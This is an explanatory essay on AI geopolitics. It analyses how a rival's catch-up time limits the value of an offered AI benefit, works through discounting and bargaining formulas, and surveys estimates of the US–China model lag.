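# How the value of an offered AI benefit shrinks as a rival's catch-up time falls

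## Offering AI benefits to a rival, and why its catch-up time matters

Several writers on AI policy have proposed that a state or company that is ahead in AI offer a rival some benefit in exchange for a concession. The leader might offer use of its models, computing power or a share of the income from AI. In return, the rival might let inspectors into its data centres or halt some line of research. How large a concession the leader can get depends heavily on how long the rival would need to get the same capability without the deal.

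Suppose the leader has a model that nobody else can match, and it offers the rival a year's access if the rival caps its training runs (the long, expensive computations that produce new AI models) at a size below what it had planned. The value of this offer to the rival depends on how soon it could have an equally good model without the deal. A year's access is worth a lot to a rival that would need ten years, but a rival that would need only four months would have had an equally good model anyway for the last eight months of the deal.

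An offer of this kind is an inducement, in which the leader promises a benefit to get a concession. It differs from compellence, the international relations term for forcing another party to change course, which relies on threats of harm.

### The argument in three steps

A rival's fallback is whatever it gets if it refuses the offer, including anything it later builds for itself. The offered benefit is worth to the rival only what it adds to that fallback. If the rival is certain to catch up, refusing only delays the benefit by the catch-up time, T, so the offer is worth only the benefit the rival would get during that delay.

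Put some invented money on it. Say access is worth $1 billion a month to the rival, in whatever mixture of profit, science and security it cares about. A year of access looks like $12 billion. With T at four months, accepting gains the rival only $4 billion, and it should refuse any concession that costs it more than that. A longer offer doesn't help. Five years of access to the same model still adds four months' worth, because after that the rival would have had its own. (A fuller calculation would also count later benefits for less than earlier ones.)

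The offer can be worth little even if the capability is enormously valuable. Meanwhile, the rival's concession gets no smaller as its catch-up time T shrinks, and it may well get larger, because a rival four months from the frontier gives up a model it was about to have rather than one it might have built in ten years. A strict cap could even leave the rival with nothing once the year of access ran out.

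A similar argument appears in work on sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis of research at the think tank GovAI, lists among the obstacles that sharing may be redundant if markets spread the benefits anyway. It notes that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling fast. Redundancy would waste some of an aid programme's effort. It is a worse problem for a leader seeking a concession, because a rival has no reason to concede anything in exchange for a benefit it will get regardless.

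### How a rival gets the capability

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, describes them as the parameters that encode a system's core intelligence. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and the developer has no easy way to take the copy back.

Most users have access to a model through an interface, often an application programming interface (API). They send requests to the developer's computers and receive the model's outputs, but never get the weights. The developer can monitor this traffic, slow it down or cut it off. The leader in the example is probably offering this kind of access.

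To build an equivalent model, the rival needs compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Export controls, which are government limits on what can be sent abroad, mainly restrict compute. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Export controls can also apply to weights. The Carnegie Endowment describes a US rule, which the Trump administration was planning to replace in 2025, that covered both chip sales and the storage of advanced weights. It divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, and a large group in between.

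Distillation lets a rival partly make up for a shortage of compute. The rival puts many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. This copies abilities that would have taken far more resources to develop from scratch. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier through talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. Anthropic has an interest in this account, because it competes with those developers and wants the controls tightened. Distillation still matters for any offer of access, because the rival can distil the leader's model through the interface the leader opens to it.

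Researchers can measure the capability lag between countries or companies, which is the time between a leader's model and the first rival model that matches it. Anthropic estimates that America leads China by "at least several months". T is a forecast of how long this rival would need to catch up if it turned down this offer. The capability lag is evidence about T, but the two can differ because the lag measures how long rivals took in the past, with whatever chips and borrowed outputs they had.

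### What the argument takes for granted

The three steps hold only if the rival is certain to catch up, the benefit stays the same size, a head start has no lasting effect, and the offer does not change the catch-up time. There are reasons to doubt each of these assumptions.

The value of an offer depends partly on how certain the rival is that it will catch up. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's domestic chip industry will challenge the American and allied lead in compute, and a rival that shared this view might fear never catching up. The offer would then partly be insurance against permanent exclusion, so counting only a few months of benefits would understate its value.

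A constant benefit fairly describes a one-off transfer, where the leader hands over today's capability with no later improvements, but it poorly describes rolling access, where the rival gets each new capability as the leader develops it. A rival that refuses rolling access and matches today's model in four months will still be behind the leader's newest model, so catching up once doesn't make the offer redundant.

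The value of a head start is harder to judge, because some gains last after others catch up. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Those bugs stay fixed after everyone else has an equally good model. Anthropic also argues that an advantage in compute compounds, since a developer with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods and use the resulting models to speed up further research. If that is right, four months at the right moment could be worth much more than four months of ordinary use. But the argument concerns the leader's own compute and research, and a rival with limited access through an interface wouldn't necessarily get the same compounding.

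Both parties can change the catch-up time, which distillation would shorten and a cap on training would lengthen. The leader can also act outside the deal. Anthropic thinks that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. A rival that expected such measures would have to value the offer on the assumption that catching up would take longer than the current lag suggests.

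### Who has proposed such offers

The most developed proposal is *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 address to the United Nations on nuclear technology. *Chips for Peace* proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group of states with three linked commitments. Members would regulate the most advanced AI domestically to a common safety standard. Those that stood to gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with countries in the Global South, in forms ranging from subsidised model access to cash. Members would also work together to keep dangerous capabilities from non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The shared benefits would compensate states for the burdens of regulation, and the threat of being cut off from the hardware would keep the group together.

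O'Keefe sees two weaknesses in the scheme that bear on catch-up time. A recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips or weights it had received, so he wants benefits that empower a country only while it stays in. China is also trying to build its own semiconductor industry, and if it succeeds, he writes, the scheme would be "seriously weakened" unless China was let in. The catch-up argument applies to hardware here because membership appeals to outsiders who can't get the chips elsewhere, and an outsider that makes good chips has much less reason to join.

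In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen asks what the US government could gain by sharing the benefits of AI. Sharing could attract more members to a coalition like O'Keefe's, and it could make the US lead more secure. For example, the United States might give a competitor specialised AI models that help defence more than attack, in return for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American model weights. With a secure lead, American developers could slow down and spend longer on safety work.

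Justen also warns that states which expect to be offered benefits for slowing down have a reason to speed up first to improve their bargaining position. This would hurt the leader because the rival's concession would become more important to get, while the rival's shorter catch-up time would make the offered benefit worth less to the rival.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a plan that relies more on exclusion. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) calls for a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would defend one another and help AI's economic benefits spread faster, for instance by aligning their rules for approving new drugs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit less natural partners that met its standards. Amodei wants membership to become steadily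 more attractive and exclusion steadily less so. His plan would raise the value of the offer and worsen the fallback at the same time, because an outsider without chips takes longer to catch up. Deliberately worsening the fallback comes close to compellence.

How much the offer appeals to a rival depends on how far behind the rival is. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in powerful AI could resemble a medieval army facing Marines from the Second World War. But his company, Anthropic, estimates the current American lead at "several months", and a rival's planners may find that delay bearable. Anthropic treats a larger lead as the condition for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states, as one would expect from the catch-up argument.

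By this argument, an offer of AI benefits is worth very different amounts to different recipients. A country with no advanced AI industry might wait a decade or more for what the leader could offer it tomorrow, so it should value the offer highly, but it has no large training runs to cap. The rivals whose training a leader would most like to restrain are the ones just behind it, and they should value the offer least because they have the shortest wait. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object to strategic sharing because of its effect on poorer countries. They expect it to concentrate power further in the United States and China and leave everyone else dependent on one or the other. A long catch-up time is a large part of that dependence, because it makes the offer valuable and hard to refuse.

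### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would be enough for a rival close behind. Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it. Monitored access to a model through an interface is benefit-sharing, while power-sharing includes giving the recipient the weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology or a veto on how the leader develops and uses its most advanced systems. Justen admits that the line is blurry, and a large enough sum of money that the leader could never take back would start to cross it.

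Justen's test case is a US demand that China stop developing extremely advanced AI. China would give up its own programme, possibly for good, in return for benefits that the United States could withdraw, so it might reasonably fear ending up with little. Power-sharing would partly address this fear. It may also hold its value better when the catch-up time is short, because waiting lets a rival build its own version of the leader's model but doesn't give it a veto over the leader's decisions. However, the leader would give up part of the advantage it was bargaining with.

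The talks in September 2026 produced nothing on that scale, though the two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, share Justen's doubt about what China would accept. They think China will not sign a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose compellence, arguing that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

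## Compare the offer with waiting

Multiplying months by a monthly benefit, as in the $1 billion example, gives a fair estimate of what a rival gains from an offer. It doesn't help much with estimating the cost of the concession, because the concession can last far longer than the rival would have waited to catch up. The calculations below make the gain and cost comparable. Their inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured what access to a frontier model is worth to a rival state, so the results are useful for showing how the comparison changes with the catch-up time.

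### The value of having the capability early

We assume the leader's capability yields the same benefit, b, every year. Signing starts that benefit T years earlier, provided the leader keeps access open for at least that long.

A benefit is worth less today the later it arrives. Economists account for this with a discount rate, r, and call a future benefit's worth today its present value. With continuous discounting, the present value of a benefit t years away is its face value multiplied by e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 due in a year is worth about $95 today.

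A benefit of b a year that starts now and never ends has a present value of b/r. If it starts T years from now, its present value is only e^(−rT) times as large. The offer is worth the difference between the two:

V = b(1 − e^(−rT))/r

When T is short, V is very close to b times T. For the rival that was four months behind and valued access at $1 billion a month, discounting at 5% reduces the $4 billion to $3.97 billion.

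With b at 100 a year, in any unit of money, and r at 5%, the offer is worth about 33 if the rival would catch up in 4 months, 57 if in 7 months, 190 if in 2 years and 442 if in 5 years. Permanent access would be worth 2,000 to a rival that could never catch up. Seven months is a natural case because *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes it to be the American lead over China, although a measured lead is not the same as a catch-up time.

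A discount rate of 5% would suit a fairly patient government, and 20% would suit an impatient company or a politician with little time left in office. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* tells British officials to use 3.5% a year, after inflation, for short-term proposals. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended lowering that to 3%. Companies often demand much more. *Sticky Discount Rates*, a set of slides based on managers' conference calls with investors, quotes the software company Intuit as requiring a 15% return when its capital cost it about 9%. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, found that changes in the cost of capital take many years to affect the returns that firms require.

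The choice of discount rate hardly affects V when the wait is short. At 20%, a seven-month head start is worth 55 instead of 57. The rate matters a great deal for concessions that last decades.

### The development cost the rival saves

A rival that stops its own programme also saves the money it would have spent on catching up. If it would have spent 40 a year, the saving over seven months has a present value of 23, which raises the value of the deal from 57 to about 80. In the formula, b becomes b plus the yearly spending.

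Accepting the offer saves the rival only money it has not yet spent. It has already paid for its existing chips, so it saves nothing on them unless it can sell them or put them to other use. It also saves nothing if it keeps its programme running in case the leader cuts off access, or if the concession is something like inspections, which leave the programme in place.

The saving can be a large part of the total. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an agreement in which two countries both pause frontier development. In the worked example, each country gains 1.5 units from the pause, of which 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from avoided development costs. Gan's numbers are illustrative too, and the deal is a mutual pause rather than a purchase of access, but a leader that counted only the benefits of its model would miss this kind of saving.

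Courts have had to price head starts in cases of trade secret theft. In a case between the software company Epic Systems and the Indian firm TCS, Epic presented evidence on what it would have cost to develop the stolen material. According to the ABA's *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (2026), an expert for TCS replied that the figure should be 30–40% lower because labour was cheaper where TCS operated. The court awarded $140 million on this basis, and an appeals court upheld that part of the award. In AI, too, the saving depends on what development would have cost the rival, which may be well below what the leader paid.

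In another case, Caudill v. Jarrow, a company used a stolen secret to start making broccoli seed extract in just four months. Siena Sylvester recounts that the jury awarded the research costs the company had avoided, plus $404,605 for the net profit on four products. Adding a saving to a profit can be legitimate, but it risks double counting. If b is the benefit of using the model before subtracting development costs, the rival should add the costs it saves. If b is a profit calculated after subtracting those costs, adding them back once only restores b to its proper size, and adding them again would overstate the gain.

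American courts disagree about whether to award avoided costs. Yoo (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes how the Second Circuit broke with other appeals courts on this, and defends the principle that an award should not overcompensate the secret's owner. The legal dispute is about fairness to a victim, so it doesn't settle what a negotiator should count, but it does show how much the value of the same head start can depend on how it is calculated.

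### Putting a number on the yearly benefit

One way to estimate b is to ask people what they would need to be paid to go without AI. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered each of about 2,000 American users a single sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month, then used the pattern of acceptances to estimate how much people valued the tools (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). The average was $124.50 a month and the median was about $11, so a minority of heavy users accounts for most of the total value. Across 115 million users, that total is $172 billion a year.

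The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which reports a later round of the survey, explains that someone who gives up a product also stops paying for it. The sum people accept to give it up therefore measures its benefit minus its price. This is the right quantity to use if the leader offers its model at the market price. If the leader offers the model free, the price the rival no longer pays should be added.

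A rival close behind, though, would give up only the difference between the leader's model and the best one it can already use if it refused the offer. The $172 billion estimate covers more than that, because the researchers asked people about losing every AI tool, and the rival would keep its own. For ordinary consumers the difference between models may be small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and people who used several tools didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one. A survey like this therefore gives something like an upper limit on the consumer part of b. Even that limit is rough, since 12% of respondents refused $500 and the researchers counted no valuation above that amount. The survey also leaves out what companies, laboratories and governments gain.

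Business customers give better evidence on the difference between models, because they regularly choose between expensive and cheap ones. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and Microsoft's cloud service. Models with openly available weights cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, yet they processed less than 30% of the text on OpenRouter. Many customers evidently thought the closed models were worth the higher price. But demand for the very best models was concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as programming, while people used much weaker models for translation and role-play. The researchers concluded that for many uses, the extra intelligence of a frontier model didn't seem to justify its price.

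*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only about 0.5–0.7% more usage. Two of Anthropic's Claude models were among the most heavily used even though they cost around $2 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) and some small models cost about 5 cents. These models differ greatly in quality, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if one model's price changed. It is fair evidence that b is above zero for a commercial user, because people who pay a premium must value the better model at least that much more. The premium is only a lower limit on b, and it counts towards the offer only if the rival can't already buy the same access on the open market.

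Military benefits need a separate estimate because they depend on what the leader also has. Suppose a new model makes it much easier to find submarines. If only one navy had the model, it would gain a large advantage. If both sides had it, each could find the other's submarines and neither would pull ahead. So a rival that accepts the offer avoids a period in which only the leader has the model. This benefit is much smaller if the leader hands over an old version and keeps a better one, because the rival stays behind.

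Gan builds this into the model of a pause by giving the two countries shares of strategic control that add up to one, so one can gain only what the other loses. The example values full control at four times everything else a country gets from survival, though Gan says that no evidence guides this choice. With that weight, the military part could easily dominate b. It is also the part a leader would least want to supply. *Sharing the AI Windfall* would classify help that changed the military balance as power-sharing, not benefit-sharing.

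### How long a wait justifies the concession

Suppose that the concession has a known total cost to the rival, K, in present value. The rival gains from signing if V is larger than K. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives the break-even catch-up time:

T* = −(1/r) ln(1 − rK/b)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes the exponential in the formula for V. With b at 100 and r at 5%, a concession costing 50 has a break-even time of about 6 months. A rival that needs 7 months to catch up should accept the offer, and one that needs 4 should refuse. For a concession costing 150, the break-even time is about 19 months. If the concession costs 2,000 or more, no catch-up time is long enough to make the offer worth more than it costs, because even permanent access would be worth only 2,000.

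Saved development costs shorten the break-even time. With savings of 40 a year, as in the earlier example, it falls from 6 months to a little over 4 for the concession costing 50, and from 19 months to about 13 for the one costing 150.

### Permanent and expiring concessions

Many concessions have no single cost. A cap on training or a system of inspections costs the rival something every year it remains in force. Call this yearly cost c. If the concession is permanent, its present value is c/r, and the rival should accept only if

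c/b ≤ 1 − e^(−rT)

At a 5% discount rate, a rival seven months behind gains by accepting the offer only if the permanent concession takes away less than about 3% of b a year. The limit is about 10% for a rival two years behind and 22% for one five years behind. It is so low for the first rival because a permanent concession would bring it only seven months of extra benefit. The burden of inspections might be as small as 3% of the benefit of frontier AI, but the burden of giving up frontier development would almost certainly be larger.

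A concession is much easier for the rival to accept if it ends when the rival would have caught up. The rival then makes the concession and receives the benefit over the same T years, so the discounting cancels out. However short T is, the rival can give up as much as b a year and be no worse off than if it had waited. A shorter catch-up time limits how long the leader can secure restraint, but the restraint needn't be less strict.

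Most real agreements fall in between. Finke reviewed the terms of earlier treaties for guidance on an agreement to limit the computing power used in training. The START treaty on nuclear weapons ran for 15 years and its successor New START for 10, while the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year term that the parties could extend by two years. A five-year concession lasts far longer than a seven-month wait, so the rival would gain from accepting only if the concession took away less than about 13% of b a year. For a term as long as START's, the limit would be about 5%.

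In the table, b is 100 a year and r is 5%. The last three columns give the highest yearly cost the rival should accept, excluding any saved development costs.

| Catch-up time | Value of the offer | Permanent concession | Five-year concession | Concession that ends at catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33 | 2 | 7 | 100 |
| 7 months | 57 | 3 | 13 | 100 |
| 2 years | 190 | 10 | 43 | 100 |
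| 5 years | 442 | 22 | 100 | 100 |

A right to withdraw makes a long concession less burdensome, since a rival that could leave as soon as it regretted signing would risk little. Finke would allow withdrawal on four months' notice, based on the shortest time yet taken to build a frontier data centre. But this would apply only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a state outside the agreement getting close to the frontier. A rival that thought it would have caught up by now if it hadn't signed might not qualify.

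The discount rate hardly affected the value of a short head start, but it strongly affects how large a permanent concession is worth making. At 20%, the limit for a rival seven months behind is about 11% of b a year, up from 3%. The rival values the seven months almost the same as before but cares much less about what it gives up in later decades. An impatient government might therefore give up more of its country's future than a patient one. The limit for a concession that ends at catch-up remains b at any discount rate.

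The expiring deal is worth much less to the rival if the concession stops its research. Suppose the rival shuts down its programme for seven months in exchange for seven months' access, and learns nothing useful in the meantime. When the deal ends, it loses access and still needs seven months to build its own model. The deal has only postponed the rival's seven months without a model. At a 5% discount rate, that delay is worth less than 2, not 57. The formula still holds, because the later months without the model are part of what the rival gives up, and they offset about 97% of b. For the rival to gain more than this, the leader would have to keep access open until the rival had built its own model, or allow enough research for that model to be ready when the deal ends.

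The problem is worse if the rival gives up its programme for good and access isn't permanent. Suppose the rival is seven months behind and gets access for five years. It gains 57 from getting access seven months early, but after year five it has neither access nor a model of its own, a loss with a present value of about 1,560. That figure is an estimate, for this example, of the loss behind Justen's worry that China could reasonably fear ending up with little.

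Renewing an expiring deal may also get harder. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, computing power keeps growing while development stops, so the later a country secretly resumed work, the less time it would need to reach the frontier. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. If b were 100, access to the frontier model would be worth about 98 to that country at the start, 70 at the first renewal and 47 at the second. A leader that wanted the same concession each time would have to offer more.

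### When the rival might never catch up

So far T has been a known number. A rival's planners would instead have a range of guesses, and the long guesses can matter out of proportion to their probability.

Suppose the rival thinks it has a 95% chance of catching up in seven months and a 5% chance of never catching up, perhaps because it can't get enough chips. If it never catches up, access is worth 2,000. The expected value of the offer is 95% of 57 plus 5% of 2,000, or about 155. Nearly two-thirds of this comes from the 5% chance. Even a 3% chance of never catching up would double the offer's value from 57.

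A leader that uses only the most likely catch-up time can badly underestimate its own offer. Using the average catch-up time can also mislead. If there is any chance that the rival never catches up, the average is infinite. If all the possible times are finite but widely spread, the average makes the offer look too valuable, because each extra year of waiting adds less value than the one before. For example, if a rival is equally likely to catch up at once or in ten years, the average wait is five years, which the formula values at 442, but the offer's expected value is only about 393. It is safer to calculate V for each possible catch-up time and then average the results.

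The figure of 155 is sensitive to how long access lasts and to the discount rate. It assumes that the leader would keep access open forever, since a rival that can never catch up would always need it. If access ended after the five years that Finke recommends, the unlikely case would be worth 442 instead of 2,000, and the whole offer would be worth about 77. Raising the discount rate to 20% has almost the same effect, because it makes benefits in later decades nearly worthless.

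Freeman and Groom recommend a lower rate, 1.5%, for public projects that work as insurance by paying out most when society is doing worst, such as preparing for pandemics. A rival that saw access to AI partly as insurance against exclusion might use a similar rate. The offer would then be worth almost 390 if the rival had a 5% chance of never catching up. Two governments that agreed completely about the likely catch-up time could therefore still value the offer very differently. With that 5% chance, its value ranges from 77 to almost 390 depending on the rate. If the rival were certain to catch up in seven months, the offer would be worth between 55 and 58 at all of these rates.

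The value of the offer depends on the rival's own estimate of its chance of catching up. Even if a leader is convinced that its export controls will hold, the rival's planners will value the offer at 57 if they are sure that they will have an equal model in seven months. A rival also gives up much less by accepting a cap on training if its programme was going to fail anyway. Planners who doubt their own programme therefore have two reasons to sign, because they value the offer more and expect to lose less from the cap.

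### Why the leader won't get the full value

V is the most the rival should be willing to concede. The rival would hope to concede less and keep some of the gain. How much less depends on what happens to each side while they have no agreement, which is a standard problem in bargaining theory.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models two parties who take turns making offers. In one version they want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might collapse. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, both versions lead to the division that John Nash proposed in 1950. In the simplest case, where both sides are equally patient and care only about money, each gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of what the deal adds.

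"Without a deal" can mean different things. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) distinguishes leaving the talks for the best alternative elsewhere, which economists call taking an outside option, from remaining in deadlock. An outside option affects the split only if it is worth more than the share its owner would get by bargaining. Say two parties are dividing 100 and get nothing while they argue. They split it 50–50. If one of them could leave and collect 30 elsewhere, the split remains 50–50, because a threat to give up 50 for 30 isn't believable. If it could collect 70 elsewhere, it gets 70 from the deal and the other party gets 30.

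By contrast, a party that receives income during the deadlock doesn't have to threaten to leave, because it does reasonably well by waiting. If it collects a total of 30 as long as the deadlock lasts, it gets that 30 plus half of the other 70, or 65 in all.

A rival's own AI programme usually fits the second example. The rival can keep training models during the talks, so its progress improves its terms even if it would never break off negotiations. Buying access from a third country, if this meant ending the talks, would be an outside option and would matter only if it was better than the offered deal. V already allows for the rival's own progress, because it counts only what the offer adds to waiting. If both sides are equally patient, the rival would therefore expect about half of the joint gain, and a leader that asked for a concession worth the full 57 to the rival would leave it with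 no gain from signing.

The theory has some experimental support. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested whether people ignore outside options that they wouldn't take. This prediction did well against the older method of adding every outside option to its owner's starting point. But people dividing money in an experiment are very different from governments negotiating over AI. The basic theory assumes that each side knows how much the other values a deal, while a rival has good reason to exaggerate how soon it will catch up. The theory's predictions also depend on the bargaining rules. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that if a party can leave just after the other side has rejected its offer, instead of only after rejecting one itself, the theory no longer predicts a single outcome.

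Delay hurts both sides, and in these models the more patient side gets better terms. With an AI benefit, delay also makes the offer worth less. If a rival is four months from catching up when talks begin, the offer is worth 33. If the rival keeps working during two months of talks, the offer's value falls to 17, but the leader still wants the same concession.

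## Estimate how soon the rival would catch up

To use these formulas, a negotiator needs to estimate the catch-up time, T, because it depends on what would happen after a refusal. Published capability lags can give a usable range for T after some adjustment. Most of the evidence compares the United States with China, so the examples below treat the United States as the leader and China as the rival.

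### How researchers measure a lag

Researchers measure a lag by comparing release dates. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, so the lag was 14 months.

The hard part is deciding when two models are equally good. Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and a model often wins on some benchmarks and loses on others. Epoch combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from exam design known as item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmarks as exam questions, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best predict all the results at once. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

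1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

so it succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that Epoch's version also estimates a slope for each benchmark, because some benchmarks separate similar models more sharply than others do. The method takes account of how hard each benchmark is, and the models needn't all have taken the same ones.

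For its US–China comparison, Epoch repeats the count for every day since 2023 on which it has scores for both countries. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and works out how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as a tie. On data up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months.

The range of four to 14 months shows how much the lag varied over time, not a margin of error. Epoch AI gives a margin of error for each model's score but not for the seven-month average. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the best Chinese models at the end of 2025, scored 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. Epoch found that the highest score in the world had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, that six-point interval covers about five months of progress, which is most of the seven-month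 average lag.

Epoch AI handled the uncertainty better in a later comparison of closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the result is a fair guide to China's position. Epoch found that the best open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is generous to open models, and the lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score.

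The average gap in that period was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, this is a lag of about seven months, with an interval from six to nine. So the same data support a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the rule for calling two models equal.

### Why other measurements disagree

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen. DeepSeek's own results showed it level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

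The two sets of results differ mainly because they include different tests. On one set of mathematics contest problems, DeepSeek V4 solved 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks but not on ones they have never seen. Epoch also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and thinks such tuning is a plausible reason.

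CAISI is an agency of one of the competing governments, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate of eight months deserves more weight than the developer's estimate of two.

The same test results show why a gap in percentage points is a poor measure of how long a rival would take to catch up. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 by 3 points in the mathematics contest and by 34 on PortBench, though each model was the same age in both comparisons. Scores on an easy test bunch together near 100%, so even a large difference in ability barely shows. On CAISI's ability scale, GPT-5.5 had about 12 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task.

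Estimates diverged further after the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the eight-month lead might have collapsed. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the gap at a couple of weeks and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought China had caught up. The newsletter Interconnects estimated three to five months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the gap was at least four months and probably six.

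Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 lagged by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On a preliminary ECI score, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Kimi K3 was good at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. It led every other model at designing web pages, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

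Kimi K3 was also weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, measured how well models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes didn't estimate the gap in months. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

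A negotiator should therefore use the rival's lag in the specific capability on offer. A rival that already had Kimi K3 would gain little from help with web design, but access to a model that finds security flaws could still save it half a year or more.

News reports from late 2026 don't establish the overall lag. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report for its four-month figure. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November of a lag of up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that Moonshot's newest model had matched an American one within 93 days. That result comes from a comparison with only one model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still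 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index.

All these figures compare released models, but an American company may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners got it. Epoch warns that its estimates may be too low for this reason. Unreleased models matter especially here because a leader looking for a valuable benefit to offer would consider the models its rival can't already buy.

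### The wait starts when the leader makes the offer

A measured lag is the time since the leader was as good as the rival is now. The rival needs to know how long it will take to match the offered model, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap. The lag and the gap are equal only if both countries improve at the same steady rate.

A simple estimate of the forward-looking gap is

T = (score of the offered model − rival's best score) / rival's yearly progress

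For example, scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161 and that of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at about 155.5. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so it would need roughly another five months to catch up. A fitted trend similarly had Moonshot reaching 161 around 23 December 2026, while the trend for Chinese models as a whole reached it on 7 March 2027.

These dates fall about 8.6 and 11 months after Mythos Preview's April release. But a rival offered Mythos Preview on the day Kimi K3 came out would have had only about five to eight months left to wait, so the offer could have saved it no more than that.

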